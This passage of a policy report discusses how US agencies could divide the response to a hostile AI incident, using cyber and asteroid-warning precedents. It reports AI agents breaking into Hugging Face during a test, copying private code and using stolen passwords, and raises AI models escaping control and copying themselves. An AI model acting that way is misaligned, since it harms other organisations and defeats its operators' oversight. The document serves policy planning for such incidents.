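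American officials had argued about the same problem in 2009. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the NSA had the best cyber talent in the government and should do more to protect civilian networks. A few weeks later, Rod Beckström resigned as head of a small coordinating centre for cybersecurity in the Department of Homeland Security. He complained that the NSA effectively controlled the department's cyber work by supplying staff and technology. He thought that having one organisation handle all the security and monitoring of the government's most important networks would endanger democracy.

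Blair and Beckström both had a point. The Department of Homeland Security needed the NSA's skills, but an agency that borrows nearly all its experts may lead only in name. In 2010 the department and the Pentagon agreed to post staff in each other's organisations. This made the help more regular, but the department was still less skilled than the NSA. A homeland security agency that led the response to a hostile AI would depend on CAISI and AI developers in the same way.

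There is little good evidence about which national arrangement works best. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Britain, Germany and France in the top group of its 2024 cybersecurity index, but the index mostly counts laws, organisations, training and cooperation, and does not measure how many attacks a country stopped. Counting successful intrusions would not settle the question either, because the countries differ in money, skills and the attackers they face. All three systems have lasted for years, which suggests that several placements are workable but is weak support for choosing any of them.

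### Asteroids: a number that starts the work

Planning for an asteroid impact is easier to divide because the tasks barely overlap. NASA finds dangerous asteroids, calculates the risk and warns the rest of the government. FEMA prepares the public for an impact. If there were time to push the asteroid off course, NASA would design the mission, perhaps with help from the Pentagon and the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories. The president would have to approve an American attempt, and other countries would expect to be consulted, because a failed deflection could move the point of impact from one country to another.

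Asteroid warnings have an unusually clear trigger. An international network of observatories sends a formal warning when an asteroid more than about ten metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025 an asteroid called 2024 YR4 passed that threshold and the network issued a warning. The estimate rose to about 3% in February, then fell almost to zero within days as astronomers made more observations. Officials did not have to argue about whether the danger was serious enough to report, and the false alarm did little harm.

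The decision to deflect an asteroid is much less settled. In April 2024 nearly 100 people from American agencies and foreign partners took part in an exercise about an asteroid with a 72% chance of hitting the Earth in 14 years. NASA's summary reported that participants did not understand how leaders would make decisions or how much risk they would tolerate. Many wanted a spacecraft to inspect the asteroid quickly but doubted that anyone would pay for one before the danger was more certain. The exercise also found that nobody had defined a plan for managing the disaster if it hit.

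These participants had 14 years, an agreed probability and an asteroid that moved predictably. They still found it much easier to say who would detect the asteroid than who would decide what to do about it. AI planners should expect the same difficulty, with far less time to resolve it. No agency can yet calculate the chance that an AI system will escape control the way astronomers can calculate an orbit.

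### The Hugging Face intrusion under PPD-41

The July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, shows how far the division of tasks for cyber attacks would cover an incident caused by AI. The intrusion was probably not a "significant" incident, because the agents copied some private code but did little visible harm to the country. If so, PPD-41's general principles would apply, including the duty of the first agency that hears of an incident to tell other relevant agencies quickly, but its arrangements for lead agencies and a coordination group would not. The allocation below assumes that officials treated the intrusion as significant anyway.

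| Task | Lead under PPD-41 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the intruder and link the two companies' incidents | FBI | Good |
| Help Hugging Face secure its systems and warn others at risk | Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA | Good, if CISA has enough staff |
| Find out whether a foreign state was involved | ODNI, with the FBI | Fair, since the centre named for this has closed |
| Keep Hugging Face's service running and deal with its customers | Hugging Face | Good |
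| Judge whether the model was working against its operators | None | CAISI could advise |
| Order the developer to stop the test | None | The FBI could ask |
| Decide when testing could safely resume | None | OpenAI would decide |
| Confirm that no copy of the agents or stolen password remained in use | None; the FBI and CISA would each do part | Nobody has to certify the result |

Dividing the task among agencies covers the victim's side well. For example, if both companies had reported to the FBI, which has a duty to link related incidents, it might have found the connection before they compared stolen passwords on 20 July. But OpenAI did not know until late in the episode that it had anything to report, so dividing the work better would have helped only if OpenAI's own alarms had reached one of the agencies.

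Under the directive, federal responders normally let an affected company decide how to notify the public and other affected companies. OpenAI was affected, since someone or something had gained control of one of its servers, but it was also running the system that did the damage. When determining who controls notification, a plan for hostile AI should treat the developer as a source of the danger, even if it is also a victim. Otherwise, the decision about whom to tell might rest largely with the company that publicity would hurt most.

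No federal body is required to judge a model's behaviour. CAISI could join a coordination group as an additional agency, but only if it were invited. The government could instead make CAISI the lead for a new line of work, which might be called model response, and give it access to the developer's logs. That would make the responsibility clear, but it would add a fourth lead to coordinate, and CAISI is still very small. Putting testers on an FBI team, as Clinton's directive did with nuclear specialists, would probably be quicker and would keep the number of leads at three.

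An order to stop is harder to arrange because PPD-41 gives nobody new legal powers. The FBI's work includes measures to reduce an immediate threat, but if a company refused a request, the bureau might have to go to court. Trump's June memorandum offers a better model for the government's classified and military systems. If the director of the NSA suspects a substantial threat to such a system, the director can issue an emergency directive to the head of the agency that uses it. The agency must then take whatever lawful action the directive specifies to protect the system, even if a contractor operates it. The director could therefore order the isolation of a hostile AI that appeared on one of those networks. Congress would have to create a similar power over a developer's private machines.

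### A trigger, a tie-breaker and joint drills

Dividing the work is more likely to succeed if everyone knows when the division takes effect. Agencies could argue in the middle of an incident about whether it meets PPD-41's test of "demonstrable harm", while the asteroid threshold leaves little to argue about. AI planners lack a reliable probability, so they would have to use events they can observe. An agent entering another organisation's computers without permission could trigger a call within an hour between the FBI, CISA, CAISI and the developer. The call would take little effort, so it would not matter much if most of the alarms turned out to be minor. Cutting off a data centre that other people depend on should require a separate, much higher threshold.

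The lead agencies also need a named person who can settle disputes between them. CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the successor to a congressional commission on cyber policy, calls for a national cyber director "with real budget and authority". The director could be a reasonable choice for AI emergencies, because the office is in the White House and leads none of PPD-41's three lines of work. Jay Clayton has more political influence as chair of the Super Intelligence Force, but he also runs the intelligence community, so he would sometimes have to judge disputes involving his own agency.

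A tie-breaker would need written authority from the president to decide particular questions, such as which agency gets the only available forensic team, or whether investigators may keep a server running for another six hours. The president could reserve the largest decisions, including a regional shutdown. The tie-breaker should also have a deputy, since he or she may be asleep or on an aeroplane. Some disputes would still go to the president or a court because Congress has given the power to a particular department, and the plan should list those in advance.

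The agencies have to rehearse together, and the people who would make the decisions have to attend. The Justice Department and FEMA ran TOPOFF 2000 without giving participants notice. The U.S. National Response Team's *Exercise TOPOFF 2000 After-Action Report* describes it as the largest peacetime terrorism exercise either had sponsored.

Clinton's directive also required cabinet members and their deputies to take part in exercises, and officials had to review the programme every year as threats changed.

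A drill for hostile AI should include situations in which the agencies' tasks conflict. For example, the FBI might need a server left running to trace the intruder, while CISA wants to rebuild it and CAISI's testers cannot tell whether the model has finished copying itself. Halfway through, the organisers could make the official who settles such disputes unreachable and time how long the agencies take to find that official's deputy.
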